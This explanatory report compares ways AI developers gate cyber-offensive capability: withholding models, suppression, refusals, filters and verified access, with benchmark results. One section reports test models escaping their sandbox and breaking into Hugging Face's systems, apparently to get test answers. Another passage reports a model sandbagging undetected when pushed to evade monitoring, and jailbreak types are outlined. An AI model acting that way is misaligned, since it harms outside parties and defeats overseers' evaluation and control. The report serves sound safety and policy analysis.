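# Gating dangerous cyber capability in frontier AI: separate models or runtime filters

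## The three ways to gate cyber capability

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems built so far, can find security flaws in software and write the code that exploits them. The same skill can help a software company repair its products or a criminal break into them. The developer of a strong model therefore has to decide who gets the skill and how to keep it from everyone else, which is called gating. Most of the examples from 2026 come from the American companies Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models.

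A developer can restrict who has access to the model, reduce what it can do, or block particular exchanges while it runs. Product names often don't make clear which of these methods is in use, so it helps to start with the tasks.

### From a flaw to an attack

A vulnerability is an error in a program that lets someone do something the program should prevent. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one in FreeBSD, an operating system for servers. Its file-sharing service copied data from an incoming network message into a 96-byte space, but the only length check allowed up to 400 bytes. A long message could therefore overwrite about 300 bytes of neighbouring memory. People had overlooked the mistake for 17 years.

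An exploit is code that takes advantage of such a mistake. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found the FreeBSD flaw, also wrote an exploit for it. The spilled bytes made the server run fragments of its own code in a new order, which added the attacker's key to the list of keys that open the administrator's account. The attack was too long for one message, so the model split it across six.

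Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) distinguish a proof-of-concept, which shows only that someone can trigger a bug, from an exploit, which gives an attacker a new power, such as running any code they choose. An exploit often needs more than one flaw. For example, the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, shuffles its position in memory, so an attacker who can write to memory still doesn't know where to write. They can find out by using a second flaw that leaks the layout. Carlini and colleagues count nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four flaws in this way.

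A multi-step attack can target a whole network rather than a single machine. The attacker scouts the network, gets in, moves from one computer to the next, and takes control. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, used a simulated corporate network in which the full attack takes 32 steps, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*.

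These distinctions matter because a developer can allow some of these tasks and block others. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the model's filters let it look for flaws in source code but block exploit writing and penetration testing (a trial break-in, which a system's owner normally commissions).

### Why the request does not identify the attacker

In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a user asks for a working exploit, with documentation, for a published flaw in React Server Components, a piece of web software. A security team could use the exploit to check that its patch closes the hole, and an attacker could use it against unpatched websites. The default GPT-5.5 refuses the request, but the same model in the setting for vetted defenders writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on.

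The FreeBSD case suggests that letting models find and fix flaws but never exploit them would deprive defenders of useful information. Compilers often insert a guard value that catches this kind of overflow, and Carlini and colleagues write that they might have judged the flaw harmless from the source code alone. Only the attempt to exploit it revealed that the guard was missing at that spot. A defender with thousands of reported flaws needs this information to know which to repair first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that safeguards that are both strong and precise are so hard to build because the same cyber skills serve both attack and defense.

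A gate therefore needs to block only some answers about hacking. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much a model adds to an attacker's ability beyond the tools already available. A model that reproduces a freely downloadable exploit gives almost no uplift. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look overnight for flaws that let an outsider run code on a machine, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

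### What each gate acts on

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They determine what it can do, so two products with the same weights have the same underlying abilities. OpenAI serves GPT-5.6 Sol to the public with filters and to vetted defenders without them, but both groups use the same weights. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Users run these open-weight models on their own machines, where the developer can't enforce its filters or account checks.

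Withholding a model limits who can use it. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview generally and instead gave it to selected companies in a defensive programme (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Someone without access cannot get around this with clever prompting; an attacker would need a partner's account or a stolen copy of the weights. The drawback is that the public loses everything else the model does well, and Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model with the highest coding scores of its time.

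Capability suppression changes what the model's weights can do. The developer makes the public model worse at cyber tasks, either through the choice of training material or by removing the skill afterwards. Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4.7, a public model released on April 16. Anthropic openly ranked it below the withheld Mythos Preview, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* mentions experiments during training to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber skill, meaning to lower it while leaving other skills alone. Where suppression works, no prompt can unlock the ability, because the model doesn't have it. It is less clear whether suppression can work for long. Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for cyber tasks. According to Carlini and colleagues, its skill followed from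 general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and the same progress made it better at patching.

A developer can also release the strong model to everyone and control which exchanges go through. It has two main tools for this, and OpenAI's React example shows both. Refusal training teaches the model to decline. In the example, GPT-5.5 replies that it can't create the exploit and offers, among other things, a scanner that checks for the affected version. A runtime filter separately checks requests or outputs during use. It is usually a classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts text into allowed and suspect. When OpenAI's filter flags the React prompt, the user sees a notice that the chat "was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk".

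With fallback, a filter sends a flagged request to a weaker model instead of ending the conversation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, hands such requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Filters still hinder honest users. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026), covering that model's July 24 release, described complaints that Fable 5's guardrails were too strict for ordinary coding and security work.

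A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's refusals or filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class. For example, a narrow jailbreak might get a filtered model to list the flaws in one kind of code and nothing more, while a universal one might unlock exploit writing, malware and intrusion together. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof, which is a lasting weakness of gates that leave the ability in the public model.

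Withholding and suppression can both produce model-level separation, meaning that the public and vetted users get different weights and the dangerous skill stays out of public reach. Both conditions have to hold, because a developer can easily ship two sets of weights and still leave most of the skill in the public set.

### Refusal is not inability

Refusal training does change the weights, so it is tempting to count it as a form of suppression. What it changes is the model's readiness to answer. Figures in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) allow a check on this. OpenAI gave several models a set of requests about exploit chains, authentication bypass and other advanced work, and counted how many each model completed:

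- GPT-5.6 Sol with its filters on: 1.5%
- GPT-5.6 Sol with its filters off: 2.0%
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier model for vetted defenders: 57.3%
- GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI made by training Sol further: 95.0%

Sol appears able to do the work, despite what the first two figures alone suggest. OpenAI also ran ExploitBench, in which a model must develop a known flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, into a full exploit. Within the standard limit of 300 turns, Sol without its filters did best, ahead of the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, though the gap narrowed at 600 turns. The model that refused 98 of every 100 direct requests evidently had a great deal of exploit skill, and used it when the task was presented as a benchmark exercise. OpenAI ran both tests in-house, so the exact sizes of the differences should be treated with caution, but Sol's lead is hard to explain if it refused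 the direct requests because it lacked the skill.

The small rise from 1.5% to 2.0% also shows that the filters added almost nothing on these requests, because the model's own refusals had already stopped nearly everything. An operator can switch off a filter immediately, but refusals are trained into the weights, and OpenAI loosened them by training again. This is part of why OpenAI has separate cyber models.

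### Exceptions for verified users

Verified access means looser safeguards, or a stronger model, for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. It is an exception to an existing gate rather than a fourth gate. If the developer withholds a model, verified users can be given access to it, as with the Glasswing partners. If the developer uses a filter, it can relax the filter for certain accounts. OpenAI does this in its Daybreak Blue tier, and Google offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026). The exception can also be partial. In OpenAI's May example, the setting for vetted users wrote the React exploit but declined a follow-up request to test it on a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber accepted the request, wrote the code for such an attack and tried it out on a local test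 service.

### What the product names hide

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same day at the same price. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls them "the same underlying model", with safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos 5. This most naturally means that they share one set of weights, though Anthropic doesn't use that word. Anthropic says Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the more than 95% of sessions where no filter triggers. The name Mythos 5 also refers to more than one set of safeguards. Cyber defenders get the model without its cyber safeguards, while Anthropic planned a version for biologists that keeps those and removes the biology ones. The announcement calls the biologists' version both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

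The name GPT-5.5-Cyber misleads in the other direction, because it suggests a stronger hacker. OpenAI described the May 7 preview as "primarily trained to be more permissive" and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. The Decoder wrote that the model "isn't smarter", which was true until the full version came out on June 22. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) introduced that version, which was both more permissive and more capable. It produced working exploits on 39.5% of the tasks in the ExploitGym benchmark, against 25.95% for GPT-5.5. The same product name therefore covered two models that differed in how much ability the public lacked.

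The table below lists the weights of OpenAI's Cyber models as "different". OpenAI does not say this outright, but it describes training the models further, which changes their weights. The label covers two opposite approaches. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and gave the public weaker Opus models. OpenAI starts from the public model and makes a more permissive and skilled version for vetted users, so the public model stays as strong as before, behind its refusals and filters. The latest pair, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, follows OpenAI's pattern. The public version of Astra, the general model, refuses advanced cyber requests, according to OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026. GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small group of approved customers. Shao reports that, by OpenAI's own account, it is better than Astra at most cyber tasks.

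| Release | Date in 2026 | Weights compared with the public model | Main gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7 | Different from the public Opus models | Withholding |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16 | Is the public model; different from Mythos Preview | Experimental capability suppression, plus filters |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | May 7 (preview), June 22 (full) | Different from GPT-5.5 | Withholding, with access for vetted defenders |
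| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9 | Same for both | Refusals and filters on Fable 5; cyber safeguards lifted on Mythos 5 for vetted users |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | Is a public model; different from Mythos 5 | No deliberate cyber training, plus filters |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | August 10 | Different from GPT-5.6 Sol | Withholding, with access for vetted defenders |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 (start of roll-out) | Is the public model | Refusals and filters |
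| GPT-6 Cyber | November 5 | Different from GPT-6 Astra | Withholding, with access for a few vetted customers |

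## Measuring how much capability needs a gate

Every gate burdens honest users, so a developer needs to know whether the model is dangerous enough to need one, and how much ability the gate would have to hold back. Developers answer the first question by testing the model against capability thresholds. To answer the second, they must also compare the model's abilities with what attackers already have.

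### The thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it meets either of two harder conditions:

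- It can find zero-days (flaws that the software's maintainers don't know about) and write working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened critical systems, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when someone gives it only a broad goal.

"Hardened" means the target has strong defences switched on. A High model needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The framework covers very large harms, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

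Anthropic uses a different scale, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack techniques but still depends on people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model runs operations entirely on its own, develops new offensive methods and adapts to keep its access. OpenAI's High and Critical ratings therefore have no exact equivalents at Anthropic. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1, although it was the strongest cyber model the company had evaluated, and still added filters to the public version because the test scores were so high. A developer may therefore have good reason to build a gate before a model reaches the top level.

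### From a known flaw to a working exploit

Anthropic ran four main tests on Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. The tests differ in how much help the model gets at the start and how far it has to go.

In CyberGym, the model gets a general description of a known flaw in an open-source project and must produce an input that triggers it. The model gets one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks.

Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test gives the model no such hint. It is named after a Google project that feeds open-source programs unusual inputs until they crash, a technique called fuzzing. The model receives a program and the point where those inputs enter, and it must find a flaw and start turning it into an exploit. The test has about 830 entry points from 228 projects. A crash earns 0.2 points, writing to memory earns 0.4, and controlling what the program does next earns the full 1.0.

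ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and the patches that fixed them. It divides exploitation into 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses, so a model gets credit for partial progress. The grader repeats its checks with different memory layouts, so a model can't pass with an address it saw once and copied into its answer.

In the Firefox 147 test, the model receives crashes in 50 categories, all found by an earlier Claude model. It has to work out which are useful and build an exploit that reads a secret and copies it to another folder. It gets five trials per category, for a total of 250. The target is Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that normally contains a hijacked page, so success would not be enough to take over a real user's computer.

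The table gives the results Anthropic reported. The last column is Mythos 5's score minus that of Opus 4.8, the strongest public Claude model before Fable 5.

| Test | What the score counts | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Described flaw triggered in one attempt | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% | 5.7 |
| OSS-Fuzz | Power to write to memory, or better | 18.2% | 31.1% | 32.4% | 14.2 |
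| ExploitBench | Share of milestones reached | 40% | 69% | 78% | 38 |
| Firefox 147 | Complete working exploit | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% | 79.6 |

The models perform almost equally well when they are told what the flaw is and only have to trigger it, but they are far apart when they have to finish an exploit. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 often gained control of a processor register, which is a promising start, but rarely went on to run its own code. A developer who had tested the models only on CyberGym would have thought Mythos 5 was a small improvement on the public model.

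These results give some support to filters that allow flaw-finding but block exploit writing, as those on Claude Opus 5 do. The support is limited because unguided discovery also improved. Mythos 5 caused a crash or better on 80.0% of the OSS-Fuzz targets, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8.

### Attacking a whole network

The UK AI Security Institute tests models' ability to attack whole networks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with planted weaknesses. Mythos Preview completed the 32-step range, "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 runs at first and 6 of 10 later. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 runs, and Mythos 5 in 6 of 10. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute took GPT-5.5's results as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one model family. This matters for gating because GPT-5.5 was a public model.

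The simulation makes the attacker's job easier. The model starts with access to the network and a stated objective, and no one responds to the suspicious activity the system records. The institute's conclusion, which Anthropic published, was therefore only that Mythos 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it is already inside.

Harder ranges show where the models still fail. "Doing Life" resembles the first range but has antivirus software on every machine, no outdated protocols, and signed network traffic that an attacker can't alter in transit. No model had completed it by June 2026, although the best attempts reached step 21 of 23. In "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in none, even though Mythos 5 had beaten Mythos Preview on all four of Anthropic's tests. The institute had only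 early versions of Mythos 5 and drew no strong conclusion from the failure. Still, a model that is better at exploits isn't necessarily better at every kind of attack.

### How GPT-6 Astra reached Critical

OpenAI's models had been improving quickly for a year before Astra. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model breaks into practice systems to recover hidden strings. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. By December OpenAI was planning as though each new model might reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

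On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in its unreleased model Astra. It had reached that view the night before, after several days of strong test results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that this was a preliminary assessment and not yet a classification. OpenAI nevertheless paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, still referred to "preliminary evidence". On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model.

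One piece of evidence was Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this may overstate the model's skill, since the old flaws in the benchmark might have been in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the benchmark from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on this version as 39.0%. OpenAI reports that Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it found and used two zero-days during the test.

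The more direct evidence came from trials on real software. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating-system kernel, standard research tools, and up to 64 subagents (copies working on parts of the task). Security experts supervised but weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had a working browser exploit after 29 hours. The experts then realised this build lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours.

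Irregular, an outside company, also tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

This makes the Critical rating harder to justify, because both of its conditions concern hardened targets. The two sets of trials may have used different targets or different standards for "hardened", but outsiders can't easily check because OpenAI withheld the product names to protect unpatched systems. The first condition also requires success against "many" systems, and OpenAI describes only two of its own trials in detail. The rating seems to be a cautious judgement rather than one that follows directly from the scores. That caution seems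 reasonable, since a model that can break into a current browser in about 40 hours would be very useful to a criminal even if it can't break into some other targets.

### The capability gap

A threshold indicates that a model needs safeguards, but it doesn't show how much of the model's skill those safeguards have to cover. They only need to cover its uplift, which a developer can estimate from test scores as a capability gap:

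capability gap = ability of the model without safeguards − ability of the best tool an attacker can already get

For example, when Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its ExploitBench comparison included two models that the public could already use, Opus 4.8 at 40% and GPT-5.5 at 34%. The higher score, 40%, is the baseline. The model underneath Fable 5 scored 78%, so releasing it without a gate would have given attackers a model that scored 38 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8.

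The baseline is less certain in practice. The ExploitBench scores for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also come from runs without safeguards, but a real attacker would first have to get past those models' filters. To the extent that the filters work, the attacker's best tool is weaker than its score suggests, and the true gap is larger.

Retries, by contrast, can narrow the gap between models. The 79.6-point gap on the Firefox test compares single attempts, but an attacker can try many times. If attempts were independent, someone using Opus 4.8, which succeeds 8.8% of the time, would need about 23 attempts to match Mythos 5's chance of success in one (1 − 0.912²³ ≈ 0.88). The real number is probably higher, because a model that lacks a technique on the first attempt is likely to lack it on the next. Even so, part of the apparent gap in ability is a difference in cost, and a well-funded attacker can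 close some of it by paying for more attempts.

The gap also shrinks whenever a rival releases a comparable model, which can happen within months. Under its framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI decides which dangers to track using a fixed comparison with what people could do without frontier AI, giving 2021 as an example year. A model can therefore remain in the High category long after similar tools have become common.

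### Why a model needs testing twice

A developer needs test results with the safeguards off and with them on. Results with the safeguards off show what an attacker would get if the gate failed and what vetted users get when the safeguards are lifted for them, while results with the safeguards on show what the public gets as long as the gate works.

Testing only with safeguards on can make a dangerous model look harmless, as with GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals. The error can be large. On one set of 60 questions in OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63.33%, but 90.00% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. The second figure is an upper limit, because Astra might have got some of the refused questions wrong. OpenAI's framework avoids most of this uncertainty by calling for tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, even if the company has to make one specially.

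Testing only with safeguards off overstates what ordinary customers can do with a model. OpenAI notes that the Astra scores it published on September 1 reflect the access it gives to vetted defenders. A customer using the default settings could not have obtained them.

Anthropic reported that Fable 5 with its filters on performed "nearly identically" to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. It based this on how the product works and did not publish separate scores. The filters triggered consistently in every cyber test, and Opus 4.8 then took over. On ExploitBench, they flagged 407 of 410 runs. The gate thus removed almost all of the 38-point gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

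However, the filters acted after 27 turns on average, out of a possible 300, so the stronger model had usually done some work before the weaker one replaced it. The test tasks were also openly offensive. An attacker would disguise them, and resistance to such evasion needs separate tests.

### How far to trust the scores

Cyber tests quickly become too easy for new models. OpenAI has retired the capture-the-flag exercises and another test that it used to identify High models, because the latest models do too well on them for the scores to mean much. Anthropic has stopped running the public benchmark Cybench for the same reason. Some of the replacements may soon become too easy as well. In SRE-Bench, models must work out how a program functions without its source code, and Astra solved 99.2% of it within four attempts, against 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores on OpenAI's new Sandbox Bench have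 more room to rise. Models must break through software like that used to contain AI agents, and Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets, while Sol succeeded on one.

Scores from different companies can also look more comparable than they are. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5's 78% come from the same 41 flaws, but Anthropic's percentage combines three attempts at each flaw, while OpenAI combined five and gave full marks if any ended in code execution. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that the benchmark gives the model the flaw, the patch and debugging tools, so a perfect score doesn't mean that Astra can break into any browser.

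A test can also miss some of a model's ability. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound, because better tools or longer runs may draw out more skill later. A model might even do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could sandbag without detection in experiments that pushed it to evade monitoring. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5 during internal use found no case of sandbagging, though monitoring can miss cases.

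Most of the numbers come from the companies that sell the models. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews the results and recommends a rating, and the company's leadership decides. A low rating would save a company the expense of strong safeguards, while a high one would advertise its model's power, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess. The AI Security Institute and Irregular provide a partial check, but they depend on the developer for access. Developers also have to make choices when they run public benchmarks. When OpenAI ran SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 browser-engine flaws, it found that the official grader often couldn't establish which flaw a model had triggered, and had another AI agent judge that part instead.

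## Withholding the stronger model

AI companies usually sell their best model to anyone who wants it. Anthropic departed from that practice on April 7, 2026, as Carvão noted in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (2026). It announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plan to release the model generally. Its Project Glasswing programme would instead let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic expected other developers to build equally capable models soon and wanted to give defenders a head start.

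### Who got the model, and on what terms

Glasswing began with eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could scan their own code and open-source code, look for flaws in compiled programs without seeing the source, and run penetration tests.

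Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic expected partners to share what they learned as far as they could, and committed to publishing its own report within 90 days.

Anthropic wanted to offer models of this strength to everyone eventually, but said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these on a weaker Opus model, where mistakes would matter less. On May 22, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It said much the same on June 2. One week later it released Fable 5 behind new filters, so the public had waited nine weeks for a model of this class. Because the release came so soon after the June statement,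 it is hard to tell how strict Anthropic's standard was.

On June 2 Anthropic also announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic chose organisations whose code many others depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. In October it began moving Glasswing members into one tier of a wider system for verified defenders.

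### What the partners found

Six weeks after the launch, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The network company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false alarm rate lower than that of human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the difference may not be due to the model alone. Still, Opus 4.6, the public model, had evidently left many flaws undiscovered.

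One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another old flaw was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model flagged 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 as serious. By May 22, reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They confirmed 1,587 as real flaws but only 1,094 as serious, so the model was usually right that a flaw existed but often overrated its severity. The partners' total of 10,000 may be inflated in the same way.

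### Why prompting cannot defeat this gate

A jailbreak works only on a model that the attacker can already use, so someone without access to Mythos Preview could not jailbreak it. They could jailbreak a public Claude model instead, but that would unlock only the skills that model already had, and it was much worse at finishing exploits.

Withholding the model also spares the developer from having to judge each request with a filter. With Glasswing, Anthropic could assess about 50 organisations before any of them sent a request.

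Withholding a model may also keep rival developers from copying its skills through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using distillation on Fable 5 to improve its own model, Kimi K3. Kimi K3 did well on general tests but much worse on exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is because Fable 5's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a rival could not have collected many such answers to train on. If this is right, withholding a model should protect its skills even better, since the public sees none of its answers. But the explanation rests on an allegation, and Moonshot may have put less effort into cyber skill.

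### Leaks, theft and the developer's own tests

Withholding depends on keeping outsiders away from the model, and Anthropic reportedly failed to do this on the first day. SiliconANGLE (2026) summarised a Bloomberg report that a small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on April 7 and had used it regularly since. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026) that one member was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group still had access about two weeks after the launch. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person, but also saw documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. According to Bloomberg's source, the group had not used the model for hacking.

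The weak point was apparently a supplier to Anthropic, not a Glasswing partner, but the partners create the same kind of risk. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. By June, Anthropic had roughly quadrupled the number of organisations in the programme. Each new partner can protect more software, but also adds people who might misuse the model or have their credentials stolen.

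Theft of the weights would be worse than a leaked login, because a developer can close an account but can't recall a copy. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what developers lose when they publish weights, including the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve safeguards and withdraw the model. Theft would cause the same losses. Lindner believes China already has access to Mythos Preview, which he inferred from how easily the forum group got in. That is weak evidence, and the group had used the model where Anthropic hosted it rather than taking a copy.

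Withholding a model also doesn't prevent harm while its developer is testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing the cyber skill of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype that it never meant to release. To measure their full ability, it had reduced their refusals and left its filters off. The models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its models' part on July 21, and later deactivated and encrypted the prototype. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments.

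The public had no access to the prototype, but it still took part in a real break-in. Developers have to test their models with safeguards off, so they need test environments that can contain the models, and they need people watching closely enough to notice when one gets out.

### How long before others catch up

Even if nothing leaks, withholding one model doesn't stop other developers from building its equal. What it buys is time for defenders, which AISI calls preparation time:

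preparation time = date attackers get comparable ability − date defenders got it

For Mythos Preview, the period began a little before April 7, since many partners had already been using the model for several weeks by then. Its end is harder to date because other models caught up on some tasks sooner than on others.

Within days of the Glasswing announcement, The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly following Anthropic's lead in restricting access to powerful cybersecurity AI* relayed a report that OpenAI was preparing a similar restricted release. GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks, Digital Watch reported. Because GPT-5.5 was public, only its refusals and filters could stop an attacker from using that ability. By the summer, four public closed-weight models had completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

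Open-weight models matter more for the end date, since users can remove their safeguards. AISI estimated in July that the leading ones trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. For each open-weight model, it looked for an earlier closed model that did about as well and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

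The estimate has several weaknesses, which AISI acknowledges:

- The seven-month figure comes from a small number of simulated networks. When a model got stuck in one, AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan.
- AISI made no special effort to get the best results out of the open-weight models, so the true lag is probably a little shorter.
- The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched were all older than Mythos Preview. The estimate therefore can't predict how quickly open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

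The last weakness matters most for Glasswing, and two later models provide some evidence about it. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found that the model completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It also failed to produce a full exploit for any of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, while the best models exploited an average of 20.

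GLM-5.3 came much closer a few weeks later. Its developer, Z.ai, announced on August 14 that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In tests Anthropic then ran, GLM-5.3 produced full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). In another trial, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and at a cost of $20.40.

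By this measure, Glasswing's head start lasted less than five months. Other measures suggest it lasted longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of cyber ability from the research group Epoch AI, and places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may have caught up at exploiting browser flaws while remaining weaker at other kinds of attack.

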